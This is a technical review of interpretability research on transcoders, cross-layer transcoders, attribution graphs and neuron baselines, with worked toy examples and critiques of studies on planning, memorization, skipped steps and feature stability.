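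Shi and colleagues propose a similar comparison for language models, to test whether a graph predicts the effect of an intervention better than descriptions of the graph's features do. They report that features with similar top examples and similar promoted tokens can have different effects, so a graph could predict differences that the descriptions miss. In their literature review, they found no independent audit of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to those for sparse autoencoders.

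### Testing whether a model plans its next words

Hanna and Ameisen used interventions to study whether five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan words before writing them. They say a model plans if a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and to prepare a suitable context for it. In the main task, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next token should be "an" if the model is going to produce "accountant". The dataset has 458 descriptions, 105 of which require "an". The two smallest models always output "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

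One study used per-layer transcoders and selected planning features by a fixed rule. A feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt, and it had to either promote the planned word or have that word in five of its ten strongest examples. The study set these features to zero when a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five when it had answered wrongly.

In cases that required "an", removing the features made the correct article less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail at the task. In cases that required "a", neither change had much effect, presumably because "a" is the default. We might expect a planning mechanism to influence both articles, but these results support that only for "an". Replacing the "accountant" features with features for "doctor" would test it for "a",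 since the model should then switch from "an" to "a".

Two controls make the result more convincing:

- Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features occasionally reduced accuracy, but boosting random features didn't improve it.
- When the researchers froze all other features, so that the planning features could act only directly, removal did less harm and boosting hurt as often as it helped.

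The second control addresses guaranteed direct effects. If the "accountant" feature promoted "an" directly, freezing the other features would have made little difference. The random control is weaker because most active features probably have nothing to do with the choice of article. A comparison with features of equal influence in the graph would be a harder test.

Similar interventions worked when the models had to choose between "is" and "are", but had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la" in Spanish. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the weak effect mainly to a lack of planning features. As with Haiku's poems, it is hard to tell whether the models don't plan or the transcoders miss the features they plan with.

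The researchers also tested rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the expected rhyme at three times their strength and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their strength. They found these values by manual search. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60% for the largest model. To check whether the changed second line led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and steered the model towards that rhyme again. The model was no more likely to produce the rhyme than after the original second line. So the features influenced the rhyme, but there was no strong sign that the model planned the line around it.

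The study also shows that information found inside a model may have little effect on its output. Classifiers trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B could predict fairly well which of four animals would appear in the next sentence of a story. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. In every model they tested, the output changed to that animal less than 10% of the time.

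### What a successful intervention leaves open

If changing a feature has the predicted effect on the original model's output, the feature's decoder vector points in a direction that influences the original, but this doesn't show that the original uses the feature as a unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, while researchers measure the effect in the original's output.

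Measuring later features doesn't fully solve this, because researchers compute those features with the transcoder's own encoders. Comparing complete activations, as in the test on the 18-layer model, depends less on whether the transcoder's features are the right units.

An intervention that fails to change the answer is also ambiguous, because the model may normally use the mechanism that was blocked. Haiku has both a path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", so either may be enough to produce the answer when the other is blocked. Other parts of the network may also become active and compensate. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't require a mechanism to be necessary for the answer before they count it as real.

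In Olah's absolute-value network, an intervention can succeed on a feature that the original model doesn't have. On the input that was repeated in training, the transcoder's extra feature writes the whole output, (1, 1, 1), which the original computes with three neurons. Subtracting that feature's contribution from the original's output removes (1, 1, 1), and any later layer responds just as it would if the original had the feature. The experiment can't detect the mistake because it changes the output after the neurons have computed it.

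Changing the layer's input would reveal the difference. If we slightly lower the first coordinate, only the first part of the original's output falls. The graph for that input contains just the one feature, so it predicts that all three parts will fall together.

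## Controls: networks with known answers, untrained networks and repeated training

We can tell that the extra feature in Olah's transcoder is wrong because he designed the original network and knows how it works. Nobody knows how Claude 3.5 Haiku works in that detail, so we can't tell whether a graph of it is correct, even if the graph is plausible and its interventions succeed. Researchers therefore also test their methods in cases where they know what to expect. Some use networks with a known mechanism. Others use untrained networks, which have learned nothing for a method to discover, or train the same replacement model twice and check whether the results agree.

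### A language model with known units

Most networks with known mechanisms are toy models that don't process language. To fill this gap, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons, but on each token the layer keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the kind of decomposition that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are supposed to find. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from passages that don't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

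The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each model the correct total number of features and the correct number of active features. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 1%, and the SAE's was 3.8 times as high. The researchers then matched each true neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The cosine similarity of these matches averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with other training methods.

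The relative gain overstates how close the match is. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the learned vector captures only half of the true vector's squared length. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24. We also can't tell from the average how the matches are distributed. Every neuron might have a match of about 0.709, or 60% might have a perfect match and the other 40% one of 0.27, hardly better than chance. In the second case, a graph would mix real units with invented ones, and we couldn't tell from the graph which were which.

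The transcoder recovered the neurons' reading weights less well, with an average similarity of 0.564. This matters for tracing because a feature's reading direction determines what a graph shows as activating it.

These results show that a transcoder with the right number of features can reproduce 99% of a layer's variance and still miss many of the layer's units. One possible reason is that reconstruction error depends mostly on neurons that are often or strongly active, whereas the average similarity counts every neuron equally. For real language models, nobody knows the right number of features, and reconstruction errors are usually much larger than 1%.

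The test is also easier for transcoders than a real model would be. Each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, as do the neurons it has to recover, whereas the gated neurons in most current models read two. More importantly, the layer was designed so that concepts wouldn't need to share neurons, so the test can't show whether a transcoder can separate concepts that do.

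In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with only 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. About 150 of the sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller layer represented. One neuron in that layer combined body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. We could train a transcoder on the smaller layer and compare its features with the original sparse neurons to find out whether the transcoder undoes the mixing.

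### Memorized inputs and a possible remedy

In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder's extra feature for the recurring input, $p$, has the form

$$y = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, it writes exactly 1 into each of the first three coordinates when the input is $p$, because 3 − 2 = 1.

Memorizing features appear only if an input recurs in the training data and training also rewards sparse activity. Olah varied both and found that their product controlled how much the transcoder memorized. Internet text contains many repeated passages, so transcoders for language models probably meet both conditions. But language models memorize some of these passages too, and a transcoder feature for one of those would be correct. A memorizing feature therefore doesn't by itself show that the transcoder is wrong.

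Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Near $p$, the original network's table for the three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the example, the memorizing feature has ones everywhere, because a change in any of the three inputs changes all three outputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

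$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 here. The full tables for a large layer would take too much computation, so he multiplied both by a random vector and compared the results. If each of the vector's three entries is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, so the average is again 6.

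In the toy network, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, though the features for the three coordinates were still slightly inaccurate. It might work less well in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match to the original network's Jacobian might also be undesirable. If the original spreads a concept over ten shared neurons, its Jacobian also contains weak responses that belong to the neurons' other concepts, and a good dictionary should leave these out.

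### When a cross-layer feature skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also go wrong by writing a late result directly from an early feature. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons:

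$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If we prevent $e$ from reaching the second layer, $i$ falls to 0.

The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no second-layer features. Its eight working features all read the original inputs. Four of them each represented one of the input combinations that should give "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one. In a graph built from this CLT, blocking $e$ would have no effect on $i$. Separate transcoders for each layer were equally accurate and recovered the second step, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

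One commenter said he cared about such errors only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied with a stricter standard, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. The right standard depends on the purpose. Two methods that always agree are interchangeable if we only want to predict outputs. But if we want to know whether a model represented a particular intermediate conclusion, a graph that omits it gives the wrong answer even when every output matches.

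Lange and colleagues argue that the usual sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. This length is 1 for a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, but only √4 = 2 for a feature that writes such a vector to each of four layers. If the activation and the penalty's constant $c$ are both 1, the penalty rises only from tanh(1) = 0.76 to tanh(2) = 0.96, whereas four separate single-layer features would have a total penalty of 3.05. An early feature that is already active can therefore write later results too with little added penalty, whether or not the original model computes them in one step.

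### Shorter graphs and missing steps

Merging steps also made the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues easier to read. On their capital-city prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Merging loses little information if the layers only strengthen the same signal, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature looks the same whether it merges repetitions or skips a real step.

Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the directions in which layers write. If one layer writes along a direction largely at right angles to the next layer's output, and the next layer depends on what the first wrote, the computation has two steps. In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, the chain of Copenhagen features in the separate transcoders looks like repetition. The mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features is more likely to be a real interaction, because the two concepts presumably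 have different directions. Researchers could check this by blocking what early MLP layers write about Denmark from reaching later ones and seeing whether the Copenhagen signal weakens. If it doesn't, the CLT's shorter account omits little.

The evidence for shortcuts in language models is less conclusive than in the toy example. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT for GPT-2 and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In separate transcoders trained in the same way, the number was similar in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all direct contributions to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs from separate transcoders they came about equally from all layers. Both patterns fit the theory, but a CLT that correctly merged repeated signals would also concentrate its features in early layers, where each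 signal first appears. The CLT and the separate transcoders for Gemma also came from different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed.

In one case study, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the graph from the separate transcoders, features for forms of "sell" combine with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and suggests that the model simply memorized the text.

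The researchers tested the verb features on new prompts and found them active in the expected place on 11 of 20 with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering the model against these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the verb direction influences the model in general, but it doesn't show how the model normally recalls this licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

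They propose penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to four layers would add about the same penalty as using four features. But a commenter who had tried this for Qwen3 saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

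### Comparing two years

Researchers can also apply a new method to a mechanism already studied in another way. One example is the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a group of MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the task with transcoders and reported new insights into the circuit.

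In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features for GPT-2, drew a graph for the 1711 sentence, and selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers. Goodfire then changed the starting year and measured how each feature affected every possible two-digit answer.

The two accounts broadly agree. Several of the most influential CLT features promote larger numbers, and in ordinary text they tend to be active just before the larger number in a sequence. The researchers used the graph to find these features without the laborious experiments of the original study.

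The details differ more. The neurons in the 2023 study adjust to the starting year, but some of the CLT features hardly do:

| Starting years that activate the feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Promotes years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Promotes years from about 10 to 30 |
| Only 11 | Promotes years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones |
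| Odd years | Promotes even years and suppresses odd ones |

The first feature would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. The fourth seems to work against the task, although it ranked 14th of 137 in influence on an answer. The last is also active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general.

The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers. This could mean that the CLT replaced a general mechanism with shortcuts, but there are simpler explanations. The researchers chose features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to the year 11, while the 2023 study combined many prompts. They also measured only each feature's direct effect, leaving out its effects through later features. Finally, the 2023 study explained only part of the mechanism, so it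 is an incomplete reference.

Selecting features from prompts with many different years would show whether the narrow ones still dominate. Tracing the same prompts with separate transcoders would also help. If those had broad greater-than features where the CLT has only narrow ones, the cross-layer design would be the likely cause of the narrowness.

### Readable features without training

An untrained network has random weights, so any interpretable features found in it can't come from what it learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described each feature, then used the description to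 judge whether marked words in passages activated the feature.

The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Reconstruction error was similar for trained and random versions in many cases. As another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors. Scores then fell to about chance.

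The last control suggests that SAEs can find describable features in a random network because it processes the same word in a consistent way, even though it never learned what words mean. An SAE can learn a feature for "the", for example, which a judge will find easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as we would expect if features became more abstract, but it generally stayed lower in the random ones.

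So a high average readability score isn't evidence that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, because the entropy results show a difference that the average scores miss. The experiment didn't include transcoders, but their readability scores probably have the same problem, because a random MLP layer also responds consistently to each word. However, a transcoder has to predict what the layer computes, and evidence from interventions on a trained model's output doesn't depend on readability. Researchers could train a transcoder on a randomized MLP layer and report its readability score alongside the score for the trained layer.

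### Training the substitute twice

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with different random starting points disagree on most of their features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose reading and writing directions both matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7. With about 32,000 features per dictionary, roughly 30% recurred. With a million, about 2% did, although these accounted for 14% of all activations. Most of the recurring features closely match single neurons.

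Features that don't recur across training runs may still be accurate. One run might divide the uses of "during" by period and another by type of text, and both could describe the model correctly. But the choice between them depends on the random start, so we shouldn't treat either set as the model's own units. A published graph might also look quite different if the researchers had trained their transcoder again. If each feature had an independent 30% chance of recurring, a chain of four would recur in full less than 1% of the time, even when the overall explanation stayed the same.

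Tracing the same prompt with both dictionaries and comparing the predictions would be more informative. If both graphs predict that suppressing the features for Texas will remove "Austin", that prediction doesn't depend on one particular set of features.

Agreement between runs isn't proof either, because the runs share the same training data and penalty. In Olah's network, the memorizing feature reduces the loss wherever training starts, so we would expect it to recur. We would expect cross-layer shortcuts to recur for the same reason. Repeated training can reveal features that depend on chance, but not errors that reduce the loss in every run.

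## Comparison: learned features against the network's own neurons

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues set a model's weak neuron activations to zero and found that the remaining neurons approximated the model clearly worse than transcoders did. This was the main direct evidence that tracing needs learned features. But a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its importance. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 that pushes the output towards "Austin" may matter more to the answer than one with an activation of 5 that has no relevant effect. Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 work tested neurons only with this kind of threshold and never applied its gradient-based tracing to them.

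### Tracing circuits through raw neurons

Arora and colleagues ran that kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, mainly with subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". The researchers used 300 such pairs to score every neuron's influence on the choice and 40 others for testing. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, the circuit $C$, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the share of it that survives is

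$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. Despite its name, the measure shows whether the circuit is sufficient for the answer. The original model does all the computing, so there is no substitute whose steps could differ from the original's. The researchers also averaged only the neurons in the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared.

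The scoring method mattered a great deal. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP freezes attention and normalization, as an attribution graph does. It also freezes the curved part of each gated neuron, which makes the neuron's activation a constant times the product of its gate and up readings. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient in this simplified model.

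RelP halves the gradient at every product of a gate reading and an up reading, because otherwise a path's score would double each time the path passed through a gated neuron. For example, if the constant is 1, the gate reading is 4 and the up reading is 3, the activation is 12. Without the halving, multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 4 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 4 for the up reading, a total of 24, which is twice the activation.

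With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Earlier, with integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The belief that neurons are unsuitable also came partly from some studies that measured in the wrong place, using the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as "neurons". Circuits made of those entries were about 100 times larger.

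The comparison is with SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons match transcoders. Grammatical agreement is also an easy case, because it involves only one contrast. The connections were much less compact than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 best neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read one by one.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas case study in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Using tracing, they found 257 neurons that substantially influenced the answer. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups that match those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's first choice for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of a set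 of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

A different model and different units led to the same groups, which is good evidence for the two-step account. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. They also chose a steering strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4, and the same freedom to choose made the transcoder case studies easier to pass.

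Descriptions of single neurons could be badly misleading. Arora and colleagues found neurons for each of the ten possible last digits of a sum. One separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly, but its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. Descriptions of transcoder features were also misleading until researchers plotted the features on the addition grid.

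*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Most neurons looked uninterpretable on a handful of related prompts, but those ranked highest by a gradient-based score had sharper peaks and were easier to read. Steering the top 100 neurons shifted the model's preference between two answers by 11 units, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that neurons are hard to read partly because so many are irrelevant to a given prompt.

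### A stronger baseline with extra training

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders directly. They split each neuron into its two poles, kept only the strongest activations at each token (typically 32, 64 or 128 per layer), and set the rest to zero. Keeping a fixed number per layer avoids the need for a single threshold across the whole model. Activations in Qwen3 grow about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold would zero out far too much of the early layers or far too little of the late ones.

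Without further changes, the pruned neurons reconstructed the MLP output poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, their error was above 100%, worse than always predicting the average output. This is probably because Gemma 3 rescales the output of each MLP layer, so a pruned output is scaled back to full length even if it points in the wrong direction. For example, if the true and pruned outputs both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.4, the squared error is 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2.

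The researchers then trained a linear map for each layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + b$$

Here $y$ is the pruned output. The map leaves each neuron's input unchanged but adjusts its contribution to the layer's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders with a similar number of active units, across models. Their reconstruction error was still higher than the transcoders'. Adding a linear shortcut from the layer's input lowered the error but didn't improve the divergence. The paper is inconsistent about how much the shortcut helps. According to the main text, it closes some of the gap in reconstruction error, but in the appendix, transcoders have a higher error than neurons with the shortcut.

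The comparison is unfair, though. According to the appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence, the same divergence they used to compare the methods. They describe no such training for the transcoders. They also trained the correction on FineWeb, the web text collection used for the test, but trained their own transcoders on a different collection. And if they pruned every layer while training the correction, it could have learned to compensate for errors from earlier layers, which transcoders never encounter in ordinary training.

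Transcoders might gain a lot from the same correction. The weighting of its two losses comes from a 2025 paper by Karvonen on fine-tuning SAEs, and Google DeepMind gave a few of its own dictionaries a short round of training on KL divergence. The divergence also varies widely between transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B it was 4.59 for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with about 47 active features, but 0.77 for one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves with 64. So the result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer, with retrained outputs, can provide most of what the model needs for its predictions, but not that they provide more than a transcoder could. Testing that would require fitting the same linear map, with the same losses and data, to the transcoders' outputs.

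Neurons performed less well in attribution graphs. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs for the same model, first with neurons and then with transcoder features, and noticed that many of the nodes were nearly the same. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both closely match those of one neuron pole. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment.

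Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 poles per layer and 2,560 dimensions, so the closest pole to a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.08. But a similarity of 0.7 is a loose match, so "copy" overstates the weakest cases. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a separate cluster with high similarity on both sides, which makes the exact threshold less arbitrary.

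The researchers examined 13 open transcoders, and the table shows a selection. The first two columns were measured two-thirds of the way through each model, at a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
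| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they activate more than ten times as often as other features. Whether they make up half or more of the activity in late layers depends on how we count. On the stricter measure, their share ranges from 14% to 59% and reaches 50% in 7 of the 13 transcoders. In attribution graphs, they made up about 40% or more of the late-layer nodes in every transcoder tested.

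Neuron features also respond to much the same tokens as their neurons. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, when the reading directions of a feature and its neuron had a similarity above 0.85, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active, but it was a poor predictor when the similarity was below 0.5. The typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest. So the transcoder often finds the neuron's direction but sets a higher threshold for responding to it. That threshold alone might explain why some features are more readable than neurons, since a neuron's weaker activations are the hardest to describe.

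The overlap helps explain why tracing through neurons and tracing through transcoders can lead to similar accounts. It also means that part of the transcoder literature unintentionally describes neurons.

### Do the other features describe the layer?

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the remaining features reflect anything in the original MLP layer. Their main test uses the Jacobian, the same table of responses to small input changes as in Olah's proposed remedy. Near a given input, each active transcoder feature $f$ contributes its writing direction $d_f$ multiplied by its reading direction $e_f$, so the transcoder's table is

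$$J_{TC} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^\top$$

The researchers compared this with the MLP layer's own table by treating each as one long vector and taking the cosine similarity. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Across six Gemma Scope transcoders, the remaining features scored around 0.1, except in the last few layers, where they scored higher. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

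Even a good transcoder can score as low as 0.3, because a few dozen active features can't cover all the directions that an MLP layer responds to. If a layer responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions and a transcoder got 47 of them exactly right, the score would be only √(47/2560) ≈ 0.14. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than in others, so higher scores are possible. The researchers calculated the best score any transcoder could get with the same number of active features, and found that the strongest neurons already reached most of that score.

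There is a deeper problem with the test, which is that it favours neurons even when a transcoder has correctly separated the concepts they share. The earlier example of a layer with two neurons and three concepts shows why. The neurons read months, brackets and dog breeds with weights (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3). If the input contains only a month, the layer's table and that of the transcoder's month feature are

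$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their cosine similarity is 10/(√28 × √10), or 0.60. With the second neuron deleted, the first would score 14/(√28 × √14), or 0.71. But the month feature reproduces the output perfectly and has one meaning, while the first neuron alone gets the output wrong and has three meanings. The feature's score is reduced because it doesn't respond to brackets or dogs, which aren't in the text. A correct dictionary would score much lower in a layer where each neuron represents many concepts.

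So we would expect the Jacobian result whether the remaining features were artifacts or were separating concepts in superposition. The result does rule out that these features match the layer's local behaviour in the same direct way that neuron features do.

The test also covers only small changes. A ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −0.1 contributes nothing to the table, but raising the pre-activation by 2 would activate the neuron strongly. Researchers make large changes like this when they remove a feature or swap Texas for California. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness under interventions.

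### Retraining and starting points

A second argument comes from repeated training. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 features that recurred across training runs were neuron features. With one million features, neuron features were no longer the majority, at 10,500 of 22,000. Still, the million-feature dictionary contained only about as many recurring features as the layer has poles.

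This result doesn't carry over to JumpReLU, the activation function that most of the open transcoders in the study use. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only about 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the recurring features were therefore not neuron features, and the researchers leave identifying them to later work. These features can't be dismissed as accidents of the random start, so the paper's broader claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the model is too strong.

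A third argument concerns how far features move during training. In the TopK transcoders, neuron features ended up almost at right angles to their random starting directions, while other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. At that value, about a quarter of a feature's squared length is left over from initialization, which is a good reason to distrust the exact directions of those features. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, which again behaved differently, most active features moved a long way whether or not they matched a neuron.

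If training leaves features near where they start, we can choose a better starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each feature's reading direction to that of a random pole, plus a little noise, and set its writing direction to zero. After training, 92% of the features had a reading direction whose similarity to a neuron's was above 0.5, up from 11%. Fewer features went dead, and with 32 active features the KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16, although the reconstruction error rose from 19.5% to 20.9%.

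These figures show that neuron directions work about as well as the directions found by training alone. They don't show that training tends to produce neuron directions, since features that stay near random starting directions would also stay near neuron directions if they started there. The 92% also includes loose matches on the reading side. On the two-sided test at 0.6, about 69% of the features still didn't match a neuron.

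### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders have a clearer readability advantage over neurons when weaker activations are included. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. When the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, its accuracy was about the same for neurons as for transcoder features. When they came from the whole activation range, its accuracy was noticeably lower for neurons. The first result supports Cammarata's audit of neuron poles, but the second shows how much that audit depends on strong activations.

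In another test, the researchers looked for single units that could classify texts on 113 tasks, such as detecting sentiment or a programming language. Neurons did surprisingly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron pole beat the best transcoder feature on 79 tasks, lost on 15 and tied on the rest. The tasks transcoders won were consistently about specific word pairs, so the researchers built a larger test of 1,500 such pairs, including "social security" and "prime factors".

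The texts without the word pair contained one of its words but not the other, so a unit that responded to "security" alone could not identify the pair. For each pair, the researchers chose the best single unit from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma Scope transcoder and almost never for neurons.

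The neurons still carried the information, since with eight units per pair in the first layer they separated the texts almost as well as the features did. The concept was spread over several neurons, none of which mainly represented it, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The size of the features' advantage depends on the transcoder. On Qwen3 4B, a transcoder with Matryoshka training had a match in 21.7% of cases, and an ordinary TopK transcoder in 2.6%. One dictionary is therefore weak evidence that transcoders in general find such concepts.

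The clearest example of a transcoder separating mixed neurons comes from the prompt "Translation of the word 'красное':", which Gemma 3 4B completes with "red". Three neuron poles in layer 22 are active on the Russian word:

- One responds to "red", but also to "transparent", "visible" and "display".
- One responds to many colours and to the word "colour" itself.
- One responds to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted" and "teddy".

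None of these neurons means "red", but the first two have red things in common. A TopK transcoder for this layer has two features whose strongest examples contain only "red". One feature's writing direction is roughly 0.68 times the first neuron's plus 0.38 times the second's, with small contributions from two other neurons. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature's writing direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

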